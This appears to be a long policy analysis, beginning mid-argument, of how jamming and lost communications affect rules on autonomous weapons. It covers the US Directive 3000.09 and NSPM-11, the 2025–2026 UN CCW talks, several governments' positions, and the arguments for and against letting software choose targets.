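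Jamming gives designers a reason to combine these orders in one drone. A pilot would mark a tank while the link worked, but if the link failed before the pilot marked one, the drone would hunt for any tank in the square. The 2012 sentence was aimed at this kind of fallback. Under either version of the rule, the drone would need senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the previous administration's restrictions. The White House gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews afterward.

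NSPM-11 does not mention lost communications, and its general requirements could support different rules. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either once jamming has cut off a weapon. But it also requires them to be "robust", meaning that they keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside their intended operating conditions. An official could cite that requirement to justify a weapon that continues its attack without a link.

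The memorandum also seeks to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. The part about companies may reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, which was partly about using its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. But an adversary can also disable a drone by jamming its communications link. The Pentagon could respond by protecting the link or by making drones less dependent on it.

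There seems to be no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a new directive, three months after the deadline. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July, and Vincent's 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare does not mention a new directive. The 2023 text, which has no specific rule on lost links, therefore presumably remains in force. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

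Just Security recommends that the update clarify how precisely an operator must define a specific target group. If the Pentagon made that change, it could also restore the 2012 sentence, since a drone that attacks only marked targets already complies with it. Setting an expiry time on the operator's choice would address the case of the scattered column.

### Should Congress set a minimum?

A directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch wants a national law or policy that covers the whole government. It would prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision strengthens the case for a statute, because the Pentagon removed an explicit safeguard and even close readers of the directive did not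 mention the change.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs statutory authorisation, and Congress may be able to require a minimum of human involvement as a condition of granting its powers. According to Vincent, the officials setting up the command intend to confer with Congress by 31 December 2026 about the powers they want. But they also wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate, which weakens Congress's bargaining position.

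A statute's effect would depend heavily on the minimum it set. The table shows how three possible versions would apply to the drones after their links have failed.

| Legal minimum | Marked tank | Named column | Any tank in a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can abort until impact | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A person selects the target or specific group | Allowed | Allowed while the group is identifiable | Not allowed |
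| A person sets the area, time and type of target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule requiring the ability to abort would prohibit lock-on guidance after the link is lost, as well as many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades. If the rule required only an area, a time and a type of target, it would permit nearly everything senior officials can approve now. The middle version is closest to the 2012 sentence but would apply to every weapon, which that sentence does not. It would need an exception for ship and base defences that have to react to incoming missiles in seconds.

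Supporters of flexibility argue that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and its surroundings, as US diplomats have told the United Nations. Congress would find it hard to keep a detailed law up to date while AI changes quickly, which is the reason NSPM-11 gives for reviewing the directive every year. A published law would also strengthen the sanctuary objection, because enemies would know that jamming stops American drones from attacking.

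These are good arguments against writing technical limits into law, but they are weaker against a short rule that allows exceptions. Congress could require a person to select the target or specific target group unless senior officials approved otherwise and reported the decision to Congress. The 2023 directive doesn't require such a report, even when the deputy secretary waives the review entirely. NSPM-11 is stricter about contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency can make an exception to keep working with such a company for no more than a year, and the agency head must report the exception in writing to the president's advisers within 30 days.

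## Lost communications in the UN talks and in other states' policies

An act of Congress would bind only the United States. Other armed forces follow their own governments' policies and any rules that states agree on. The main talks on such rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). States could later put these elements into a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

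### What the December 2025 draft would allow

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected states' proposals on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in a draft that he kept revising. The version dated 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention jamming or lost communications, but several of its clauses would affect what a weapon may do once nobody can communicate with it.

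The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator set the target parameters in advance, so a drone that a commander orders to attack any tank in a square counts as autonomous. The draft's limits apply to that drone but do not forbid the order.

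| Subject of the clause | What a jammed weapon could still do | What the clause would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | Attack, if its commander could foresee the effects | A search of an area the commander knows too little about |
| Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Search and attack within those limits | Attacks after the time or the permitted number has run out |
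| Changes to the mission | Follow a fallback plan that people programmed before launch | A significant change that the weapon makes without human intervention |
| Deactivation | Carry on until a built-in mechanism stops it | A weapon that nobody can switch off in time and that cannot stop itself |
| Perimeter and military objects | Attack military objects inside the perimeter | Attacks outside it, or on civilian objects |

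The clause on effects is a prohibition. The other clauses list measures that states "should" take, although the draft also requires states to take these measures into account when designing, developing and using weapons.

The deactivation clause comes closest to a rule on lost links. It asks states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a state could satisfy the clause with only a radio command to switch the weapon off, which jamming would block, or with only a timer. The draft doesn't specify what should trigger the mechanism, so a weapon could deactivate itself when it loses contact, when its time runs out or when its battery is nearly empty.

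Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search 10 square kilometres for military trucks for two hours, and jamming cuts the link after five minutes. The munition could search for another 115 minutes and attack a truck that nobody has seen. It would stay within every limit in the table as long as the commander could anticipate the effects and the munition shut itself down after the two hours. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require a switch-off command as well as a timer, but jamming would still block the command. To stop the munition earlier, the clause would have to require it to shut down when it loses contact, much as the 1907 rules required stray mines to become harmless after control was lost.

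### Whether people must be able to intervene throughout

Delegates argued about recall at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, records the reactions to an Irish proposal. Ireland wanted people to make the necessary legal judgements and to keep the ability to act on them "throughout the operation of the system". Read literally, the proposal would rule out any autonomous weapon that keeps flying after losing its link.

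Singapore objected that the wording seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, leaving no time for anyone to intervene. Finland said every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard software could still abort it at any point. The software can do so only in response to dangers it has been programmed to recognise.

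Norway denied that the proposal required constant control. On its reading, whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Norway based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to cancel an attack, and warned against assuming that a decision made before activation is always enough. Norway presented its reading as flexible, but it would be hard to satisfy under jamming. If a bus stops beside the target while the link is down, the law may require people to reassess the attack when they cannot send the result to the weapon.

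Pakistan distinguished between requiring care and requiring capacity. A commander who planned diligently would satisfy a rule that required only care, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. Compliance with a rule about capacity would also depend on whether anyone could constrain the weapon. Israel took nearly the opposite view, saying that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision.

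The delegates also disagreed about word order. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested ongoing control over the weapon. Pakistan feared that readers would conclude from the new one that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to link "human" to both judgement and control. Under the chair's wording, a state could more easily argue that software which keeps a jammed drone inside its search area counts as control.

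### From the draft to the report of 4 September

The experts reached consensus during the night of Friday 4 September, according to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). By then they had clarified which weapons the text covers. A United Nations transcript records the chair explaining on the last day that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can hunt for targets after losing its link therefore counts as autonomous, even if its owner plans to use it only with a pilot. The current US directive depends on intended use instead.

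The chair explained the phrase "specific group of targets" much as the 2023 US directive does. It covers a formation that people have identified themselves, but not a class of targets. A drone that can attack only the truck its pilot marked would therefore not fit the description, but one that can switch to another truck after losing the first would.

Delegates had earlier discussed whether a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose its target but not the moment it engages. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate answered that the essential question is who determines the target, not when the weapon acts on that decision. On that view, a munition could circle a bunker chosen by a person for hours without a communications link, then dive on it, and still not count as autonomous.

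The clause on changes to the mission became more explicit about permission. The December draft barred significant changes "without human intervention". The version delegates debated in September required a person to execute or authorise the change. Authorisation can come before launch, so a commander could approve in advance a switch to searching if the link fails. Türkiye put a similar reading on record hours before the group adopted the report. It said the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier, and nobody spoke up to disagree.

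Several safeguards disappeared, some of them before the final week:

- The restriction to military objects was already missing from the draft report that the chair circulated in July.
- In the last week the chair proposed removing the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.
- On 3 September he removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. In another United Nations transcript he explains that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties.
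- On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had language on "predictable" and "reliable" operation, ethical considerations and human review of targets removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

A limit on engagements would have been especially useful under jamming. Norway described it as a cap on the number of attacks before someone has to authorise more. A drone carrying four bombs with permission for one attack would need new authorisation before dropping the second, which it could not receive without a link. The December wording did not specify whether the cap applied to each drone or to a whole swarm. If it applied to each drone, a swarm of 20 with permission for one attack each could still make 20 attacks.

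Reliability also matters more once the link is lost, because no operator can correct a mistake. The deletion of the text on human review is harder to assess. The nearest clause in the December draft only called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that select and engage targets, and a commander could arguably do that before launch. A stricter duty to review each target just before the strike would have stopped a jammed weapon from attacking anything new.

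The Post's account relies on three people familiar with the talks and on documents, and neither government answered its questions. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that small delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Austria later complained publicly that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, which broadly supports these accounts. Reports of the deletions do not list the deactivation clause, so some version of it probably survived.

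### The ICRC's position and its two additions

The ICRC told delegates that the law of war requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. A weapon without a communications link could meet this standard if its users had limited it tightly enough beforehand. The ICRC therefore regarded the draft's limits as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, whereas Israel and Canada treated them as options to suit the circumstances.

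In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation urged states to adopt the draft report and begin negotiating a treaty in 2027. It also proposed two additions:

- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people;
- a restriction of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

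Neither addition mentions communications, but both would restrict what a weapon could attack after it lost contact with its operator. The ban would forbid armies from sending drones to hunt soldiers on their own, as reportedly happened in the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. The ICRC supports the ban partly because of the danger to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

The second addition would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, because the status of other targets can change while a weapon is out of contact. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use. A commander might be right to program a drone to attack the bus in the morning, but by noon it might no longer be a military target. A tank remains a military object, although its crew may have surrendered or civilians may be standing beside it. A petrol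 station like the one in Zaporizhzhia is not military by nature, so the restriction would have prohibited an autonomous attack on its fuel tanks even if the army using it had refuelled its vehicles there.

The military disadvantage of this protection is that an army could not use autonomous weapons against ordinary lorries carrying ammunition, even when its communications were jammed. The ICRC accepts that disadvantage because the software would otherwise have to judge how people are using an object, which is much harder than recognising a tank.

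### What seven governments have said

The table covers public statements by seven governments at the CCW meetings in September 2026. "Silent" means only that the government does not seem to have addressed the point there.

| State | Lost links | Stopping a weapon after launch | Control before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Silent | Silent | Counts limits on the weapon and on how and where forces use it |
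| Australia | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Netherlands | Silent | Silent | Silent; its ambassador spoke as chair |
| Russia | Silent | Silent | Each state should choose its own methods |
| China | Some small weapons deactivate themselves | Designers should include the means "as needed" | People should be able to give reliable authorisation |
| Ukraine | Silent | Apparently supports the deactivation clause | People must determine that the expected effects are lawful |
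| Türkiye | Silent | No need for constant direct control | Permits autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised |

China came closest to stating a policy on lost links. Its delegate said that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically after they are disconnected. China wanted designers to include "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, but it did not propose automatic deactivation as a rule. Each state would therefore decide whether a weapon needs these capabilities.

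China also wanted to keep the limit on types of target but drop the limits on duration and area, because different battles call for different measures. The text would then not limit where or for how long a jammed weapon could search for tanks, though the general law of war would still apply.

The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of a state's control over its weapons, and warned against focusing on one moment in a weapon's life. By this reasoning, an expiry timer or a well-chosen response to a lost link could count as control. The position is consistent with Britain's earlier promise of human involvement throughout a system's life, but leaves open whether a British weapon may attack a new target while out of contact.

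Russia told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that human control is important for complying with the law. But it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said states should decide the forms of control themselves. Under this approach, a state could treat a list of target types loaded before launch as sufficient control.

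Ukraine supported the text and opposed removing the explanation of control. It also defended one of the control measures by citing parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. The transcript doesn't identify the measure, but deactivation fits best, given the Hague rule on stray mines and torpedoes. Ukraine did not discuss jamming, although its forces probably have more experience of lost links than those of any other state in the talks except Russia.

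Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. Australia broadly supported the revised draft and saved its comments on the human role for an informal session. The sanctuary objection may explain why governments say so little about lost communications. But a government could publish a general rule, such as a ban on choosing new targets without a communications link, and keep the details of each weapon secret.

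### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The experts had asked it to endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives the campaign's count halfway through the week.

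*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and much of his account concerns closed meetings. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", and supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three they had been removed.

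The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They have not decided whether it will have legal force, and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference left this to the experts' recommendation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably. Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

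A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include a clear rule on lost links, because its supporters would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. The experts in the CCW can still add such a rule, but any one state can block it. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

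## Does jamming force militaries to let machines choose targets?

The UN talks are not due to produce an instrument until 2028, and until then each armed force will decide for itself what a jammed weapon may attack. The table compares their choices so far, from weapons whose targets are chosen by people to those whose targets are chosen by software.

| Weapon | Link lost, and when | Who chose the target | Last human decision to impact | If it does not find the target |
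|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Control link, often near the target | Pilot | Almost none while the link holds | Crashes once the link is gone |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Cable, only if it breaks | Pilot | Almost none | The pilot can look for another |
| FPV drone with lock-on | Control link, after the pilot marks a target | Pilot | Usually 8 to 20 seconds | Varies; one common module holds its course |
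| Early Geran | Satellite navigation; no control link | Planner | Up to several hours | Hits at or near the coordinates |
| Brimstone in laser mode | Laser spot, if something blocks the view | Person aiming the laser | Almost none | Not stated |
| Harop | Control link, when jammed | Operator | Seconds, while the link works | Not stated |
| US collaborative combat aircraft | Control link, when jammed | Operator | About 40 seconds | Returned to base by default under the 2024 policy |
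| Wire-guided torpedo | Wire, if it snaps | Crew; after a break, possibly the torpedo | Seconds with the wire, minutes without | Searches with its own sonar |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | No control link after launch | Crew chose a ship; the seeker could take another | About half an hour | Searched in a snaking pattern |
| Autonomous Molniya | No control link after launch | Person chose the site; software reportedly chose the object | About 20 minutes | Not known |
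| Geran with mesh radio | Control link, over a jammed city | Operator; after link loss, reportedly software | Seconds with a link; otherwise as long as the fuel lasts | Reportedly searches until the fuel runs out |
| CODE aircraft in tests | Control link, for long periods | Supervisor; when cut off, apparently software | Not stated | Continues the mission |
| Bumblebee without a pilot | Control link, when jammed | Software, from a database | Not stated | Not stated |
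| Ukrainian long-range drone, in the ministry's account | Control link, near the target | Software, within a set grid | Not stated | Not stated |
| Russian swarm drone, 2025 | Not stated | Reportedly software | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harpy | Needs no control link | Software, among enemy radars | Up to nine hours | Not stated |
| CAPTOR mine | Needs no control link | Software, among passing submarines | Potentially very long | Keeps waiting |

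The Russian swarm drone reportedly navigates by terrain, picks a target and strikes it without an operator's approval. It has a range of up to 80 km. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert reported a group of six, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise each other, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 a day, a rate of more than 10,000 a year.

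Yet Kateryna Bondar called the July 2026 Molniya strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Russia may have launched far fewer swarm drones than the reports suggested, or those drones may have hit only soldiers and equipment. Investigators may also be unable to tell such strikes from others.

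In some weapons, software chose the target whether or not there was jamming. The Harpy, CAPTOR and the autonomous Molniya had no control link to jam, because their designers had decided before launch that software would choose. In the mesh-radio Geran, the CODE aircraft, the Bumblebee and the drones that Ukraine's ministry described, software may have taken over the choice because the link was lost. The public evidence for these four cases is one adviser's account, tests against virtual targets, and general descriptions by a brigade and a ministry.

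### The argument for necessity

Clayton Swope argues that militaries need some weapons that can choose targets without contact with an operator, because no army can know before a mission which communications links will work. Soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can keep fighting and win, he writes, but "If remotely operated machines are cut off, they do not work." He would give these weapons two modes, as in Bullfrog, an American counter-drone system, and use full autonomy only where conditions require it.

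Swope accepts that such machines will make mistakes, but argues that people also hit the wrong targets, sometimes out of revenge, which software doesn't feel. He would also rather the United States and its allies set the precedent for these weapons than leave it to Russia and China.

Others talk about this development as if it were already happening, rather than proposing it. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that it can no longer be stopped. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a balance between a country's survival and ethics.

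The argument depends on six premises:

1. Some control links will fail whatever engineers do.
2. Some will fail before a person has chosen a target.
3. The army cannot afford to lose the attacks that jammed weapons would abandon.
4. No other weapon or method can hit the target in time.
5. The enemy will let its own weapons choose, so restraint brings nothing in return.
6. The software chooses well enough for the attack to be lawful.

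Almost everyone agrees that jamming will cut communications links, but the timing is less certain. A jammer on the target usually leaves the pilot time to lock on, but jammers along the front line or across a city may cut the link before the pilot can do so.

The loss from an abandoned attack depends on the weapon. At Jajcay's hit rate of 43 per cent, two ordinary FPV drones sent in succession have about a 68 per cent chance of at least one hit. Three, which together cost about $1,500, have an 81 per cent chance. The real chances are lower, because later drones often meet the same jammer as the first. Still, an army can replace a $500 drone far more easily than a cruise missile or an uncrewed jet. The argument that abandoned attacks waste weapons is therefore strongest for expensive ones, but those are also the weapons for which a satellite terminal or a second radio is easiest to justify.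 A drone cut off from its operator can also do useful work without attacking, such as the searching and reporting that Matthew Corbett proposes.

Swope's 2024 premise about the enemy has since gained support. The Nvidia computer in the Molniyas costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, the Monokhrom. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Export controls are therefore unlikely to keep such weapons rare.

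Russia's opponents would need to copy its weapons that choose their own targets only if those weapons gave Russia an advantage that cable, satellite links or better defences could not offset. There seems to be no public evidence of that so far. Russian software that picks out a propane tank does not make a Russian truck harder for a Ukrainian pilot to find.

Supporters sometimes fail to distinguish between a weapon steering itself to a target and choosing one. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, apparently the political scientist Michael Horowitz, describes a drone that loses its data link in the last kilometre and continues to the target, which he calls "an absolute necessity" under heavy jamming. An ordinary lock-on module can do this, so the need to finish an attack does not show that the drone must choose its own target. But the drone in his example may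 also carry a library of targets it is allowed to hit, which would matter most if it could choose among them.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept the facts about jamming and still deny that it settles who should choose the target. Jamming cuts off a weapon's position fixes, its steering commands and its pilot's view, but software can navigate and steer the weapon without choosing what to attack.

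Practice in Ukraine largely fits this view. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until neural networks took over for the last stretch, and that full autonomy might be possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Russia's mass use of autonomous Molniya drones, reported less than three weeks later, suggests that Russian commanders disagreed. But Meduza wrote in August that both armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

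The two armies could also have responded to jamming by relying more on software, but they mostly chose cable instead. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both shifted their effort to fibre-optic drones when machine vision proved unreliable in 2024 and early 2025. Russian developers had worked on cable alongside machine vision, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

Militaries have even less reason to let software choose when the target is fixed. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could not move, so a planner could have marked one tank on a satellite picture and had the drone match that picture to what its camera saw. Training the software to recognise propane tanks in general may have saved that work or made up for navigation errors, but jamming did not require it.

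In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published one of the fullest versions of the sceptical case. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but argues that they also count against autonomous attacks, because nobody is left to notice an error. Software trained on examples also does badly on scenes unlike its training images, and gives no warning when this happens. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well over Russia or Germany.

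A defender who jams the link between a drone and its pilot also decides when the drone must rely on its software, and can put out decoys that could fool the software but would not have fooled the pilot. Jamming therefore makes the software more useful to the attacker, but also makes it easier for the defender to deceive.

Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of data from combat or social media, and can retrain them quickly as conditions change, according to Bondar's study for CSIS. This shortens the time the software is out of date. But retraining doesn't help on the day Russian crews first paint stripes on their trucks, and a drone without a link can't alert an operator to anything unusual.

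Some sceptical arguments are also weaker than they seem. ARI draws much of its evidence about brittle software from systems backed by human analysts, and the failures it describes could mislead those analysts too. The relevant comparison is between a jammed drone's software and whatever the army would use instead, which might be unguided artillery.

### Moving targets beyond the reach of a cable

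A supply truck 100 km behind the front is the hardest case for the sceptics. No small drone can carry enough cable to reach it, and a planner can't set its coordinates hours ahead. If the link fails before an operator has marked the truck, the army has to let software choose the target or give up the attack.

Jamming forces a military to let software choose a target only if the target is beyond cable range, it moves, and the link fails before an operator can mark it. Suppose an army wants to hit 100 targets, of which 40 are beyond cable range and 20 of those move. If the link lasts long enough for an operator to mark 15 of the 20, software would have to choose the other five. If jamming always cut the link before anyone could mark a target, software would have to choose all 20. These numbers are invented, and no armed force seems to have published real ones. The targets left to software are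 also likely to be more important than most, because a defender with few jammers will put them around what it most needs to protect.

Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines shows that people can often stay involved at this distance. Hornet operators still mark the target themselves. The defence ministry describes a larger role for software, but its description does not show that the drones had to operate without an operator's approval. Even a link as slow as the one planned for CODE could carry that approval.

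Long-range drones can be used against fixed targets as well as moving ones. In May 2025 a Ukrainian company announced the first missions of GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the government minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that such a mothership could find and strike targets autonomously, and named aircraft, air-defence systems and critical infrastructure. Infrastructure does not move, and parked aircraft often stay put long enough for a planner to choose them, but mobile air defences may not. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was, because it was still in testing.

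The pressure to let machines choose targets depends heavily on access to satellites. Russia has lost nearly all use of Starlink, and Ukraine then jammed the mesh radios that Russian operators used over Kyiv. An army in that position can argue more credibly that it needs autonomous weapons than one whose drones still have a satellite link. But needing a way to hit moving targets does not make every autonomous attack on them lawful.

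A military that needs a weapon can still choose to go without it, as the Pentagon did when it gave up LOCAAS. But that choice would be much harder for a country whose front depends on cutting a supply road, and the argument for necessity is most convincing in such a case.

### Do limits loosen step by step?

Many critics worry more about the order in which armies adopt these weapons than about any one weapon. An army begins by letting software steer a drone to a target that the pilot has marked. Thousands of drones then carry a camera and a capable computer, so the army can add recognition software through an update. The software starts to suggest targets, and a pilot who now has several drones to watch accepts most of the suggestions. Letting a drone act on its own suggestion when jamming cuts the link then looks like a small change, and the army can reach this point without anyone openly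 deciding that machines should choose whom to kill.

The air-defence systems that Bode and Watts studied followed this pattern, although policymakers never stated that people should have a smaller role. Specialists in how people work with machines recognised the problem, and some forces adjusted their tactics, but nobody seriously reconsidered adding more automation. Bode and Watts think such practices undercut the UN talks, because armies are already getting used to less human control while diplomats are trying to define it.

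ARI gives an institutional reason as well, which is that limits become much harder to impose once a programme has suppliers and supporters and units depend on the weapon. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

Several cases fit the argument. The Fourth Law sells terminal guidance and plans to add automatic targeting later. The Molniya had lock-on before Russia built a version with no antenna. The Pentagon dropped its explicit sentence on lost communications, and safeguards disappeared from the UN text. Even where a person still formally chooses the target, the pilot's role may be shrinking. A speaker in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* praises AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square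 when the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who confirms that square has chosen the target, but with very little information.

In other cases, people gained more control over a weapon. Britain added a laser to Brimstone so that a person could guide it. IAI gave the Harop an operator, although the Harpy had none, and the US Navy put a satellite link on the Tomahawk. These cases show that militaries can take back control from a weapon's software when they have a reason to, but they are weak evidence that human control will hold under heavy jamming. Britain made its change for wars in which the enemy could hardly interfere with British aircraft, and the Harop and Tomahawk depend on links that an enemy can jam.

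The US Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapon release by its uncrewed jets. That promise is a better test of whether jamming forces militaries to let machines choose targets, because the service expects to fight an enemy that jams. Nobody will know whether the Air Force will keep it until a war in which jammed aircraft keep turning back.

Militaries also do not always get lock-on guidance working well before they try weapons that choose their own targets. In May 2025, Russia was reportedly testing swarm drones that picked their own targets, while ordinary lock-on still worked poorly on small drones. A rule against expanding lock-on guidance would not have stopped a developer who started with autonomous weapons.

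ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum that would be hard to weaken. The law would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exclusions for defences that must react quickly. A drone without a link could never comply if the five seconds had to come just before the attack. If they could come before the link failed, a pilot who took five seconds to mark a truck would comply, and so might a commander who had approved a search hours earlier.

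ARI would also let operational commanders waive the rule. These commanders lose drones to jamming, so waivers would probably be most common where jamming is worst. The exception would be harder to turn into normal practice if commanders had to report each waiver and waivers expired after a few days. Gordon (2026), in *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, also calls for action now, while armies are still deploying and testing the drones. Delay makes looser limits more likely, because a later rule would have to restrict more existing weapons.

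### Jamming and the other motives

Armies want autonomy for many reasons besides jamming. Ukraine's military aims to take its soldiers out of direct combat, which Bondar's study calls "an existential necessity" because Russia has far more people. Soldiers also get tired and frightened, and can't absorb all the video and sensor data that reaches them. Pilots can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas they used to need many hours of flying.

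One way to separate these motives is to ask which tasks an army would still give to software if all jamming stopped.

| Task given to software | Need without jamming | Reasons that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Much smaller | Backup if equipment fails |
| Steering to a marked target | Smaller | Pilot error, short training, hills and trees that block the signal |
| Searching video for targets | About the same | Too few people, fatigue, objects too small for a person to make out |
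| Coordinating many drones | About the same | One operator for several drones |
| Choosing the target | Smaller, but still present | Speed, scale, flying without a radio signal that detectors can pick up |

Jamming explains the first two rows well, but the last three much less. Ukraine's cabled drones help test this explanation because radio jamming doesn't affect their control link, yet a force short of pilots would still want them to do more on their own.

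The stronger reason to let Bullfrog, Swope's example, fire by itself is that the drones it shoots down arrive fast and in large numbers. Jamming matters less because the crew can presumably stand close enough to control it by cable. Swope's arguments about revenge and about setting the pattern before Russia and China do would be the same without jamming.

A government can honestly cite jamming as a reason for wanting a weapon even if it has other good reasons, such as a shortage of soldiers. It can also keep soldiers out of combat while people still decide when to engage. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, and people steered all of the machines remotely. Bondar found that Ukraine's long-term aim was to use autonomy wherever it helped while keeping human input in the decision to engage. The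 tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets suggest that this aim may since have shifted.

Jamming and a shortage of pilots can both push a military toward weapons that choose their own targets, but the two problems have different remedies. Cable, relays and better radio counter jamming, but they don't help an army that has more drones than pilots. Such an army could have one person approve targets for many drones over a slow link, which saves labour and keeps the decision with a person.

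Procurement records would show which motive matters more. Jamming is probably the main reason if an army installs target-choosing software mainly on radio drones for heavily jammed sectors and switches it off when the link is good. If the army also puts the software on cabled drones, or uses it where nobody is jamming, it has other reasons for letting machines choose. The Molniya drones flown over Zaporizhzhia carried no radio, so they could not be switched back to radio control.
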